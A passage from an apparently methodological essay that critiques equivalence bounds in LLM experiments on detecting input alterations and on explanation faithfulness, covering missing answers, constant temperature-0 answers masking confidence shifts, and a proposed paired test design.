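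But a control with an AUROC of about 1 doesn't show the procedure can measure an advantage of a fraction of a percentage point. A harder control would mix a few of the trained model's answers into the ordinary model's data. Replacing 1% of the pairs should raise the AUROC by about half a point, and a sound analysis should recover that rise.

Missing answers are a bigger problem for the bound. The estimate of 0.5007 uses only pairs in which the scoring program could read both answers. When Ferrara counted unreadable answers as no evidence of a change, *d′* went from +0.004 to −0.122. At the answer rates these data imply, this shifts AUROC by roughly two points, more than ten times the 0.15-point bound. In a separate set of runs on three models, 14.4% of answers were unreadable after an alteration and 11.1% without one, so alterations affected whether the models gave a readable answer. Ferrara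 reports both analyses and notes that neither supports detection, but the tight bound holds only for the readable pairs.

### How constant answers tighten the bound

A sample of 11,216 pairs is too small by itself to give such a narrow bound. If every answer had been an independent coin flip, the standard error would have been about 0.33 points, and the smallest supported margin would have been about 0.6 points instead of 0.11. Ferrara's p-values imply a standard error of only about 0.02 points. If the pairs were independent, the models' answers must have differed between the altered and unaltered runs in only about two dozen pairs.

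The answers barely changed because each model had a default answer. In a smaller experiment covering all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" in all 94 altered and all 96 unaltered runs with a readable answer. Mistral-7B answered "yes" about nine times out of ten in both conditions.

The narrower bound is legitimate, because paired answers that rarely change give precise evidence about the difference between *h* and *f*. Someone who sees only "yes" or "no" learns nothing from an answer that is always "no". But a constant answer may hide a change in the model's probability of answering "yes". Ferrara ran the models at temperature 0, so even if an alteration had raised that probability from 5% to 30%, the model would still have answered "no" every time.

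Qwen's stated confidence suggests that something like this happened. The model was on average 86% confident in its "no" when nothing had changed and 62% confident when something had. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, while its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An exact bound on the answers rules out an advantage over chance of more than about 1.6 points, but the observed advantage for confidence in the same runs was 14.7 points. A researcher who scored only the answers could have correctly reported a negligible effect on them and missed a sizeable effect on confidence.

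The confidence result is less certain than its 95% interval of 0.572 to 0.723 suggests. Ferrara picked it as the largest of eight estimates, although it would remain significant after correcting for that. More seriously, the 190 runs used only 24 questions, but the interval was calculated as if every run were independent. In the worst case, where repeated runs of the same question are nearly identical, the interval would be about twice as wide and would just reach 0.5, so the finding needs to be replicated with more questions.

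In both studies, a coarse outcome gave a result of exactly zero where a finer one could show a change. Researchers claiming equivalence should therefore state which outcome the claim covers, for example "the yes-or-no answer" or "the text under greedy decoding". If the claim is broader, they should also test a finer outcome, such as the probability of "yes", with its own margin.

### The test that is still missing

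A limited search in October 2026 found no study that applies an equivalence test to explanations after changing a factor in the input. The closest studies measure something else. Cheah and colleagues, for example, count an explanation as faithful if it mentions an inserted phrase that changed the decision or omits one that didn't. That definition doesn't cover whether the other stated reasons stay the same.

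Eftekharizadeh's questions would suit such a test well. A researcher could have a model explain the same fixed answer under two hints that both contradict it, and score whether each explanation gives a particular reason, such as a fact stated in the question. If the reason appeared in only one of the two explanations for 14% of questions, as in the earlier paired example, one explanation per hint for each of the 2,116 questions would give 80% power at a margin of about 2.4 percentage points, assuming the choice of hint has no true effect. As a positive control, the researcher would change the stated fact.
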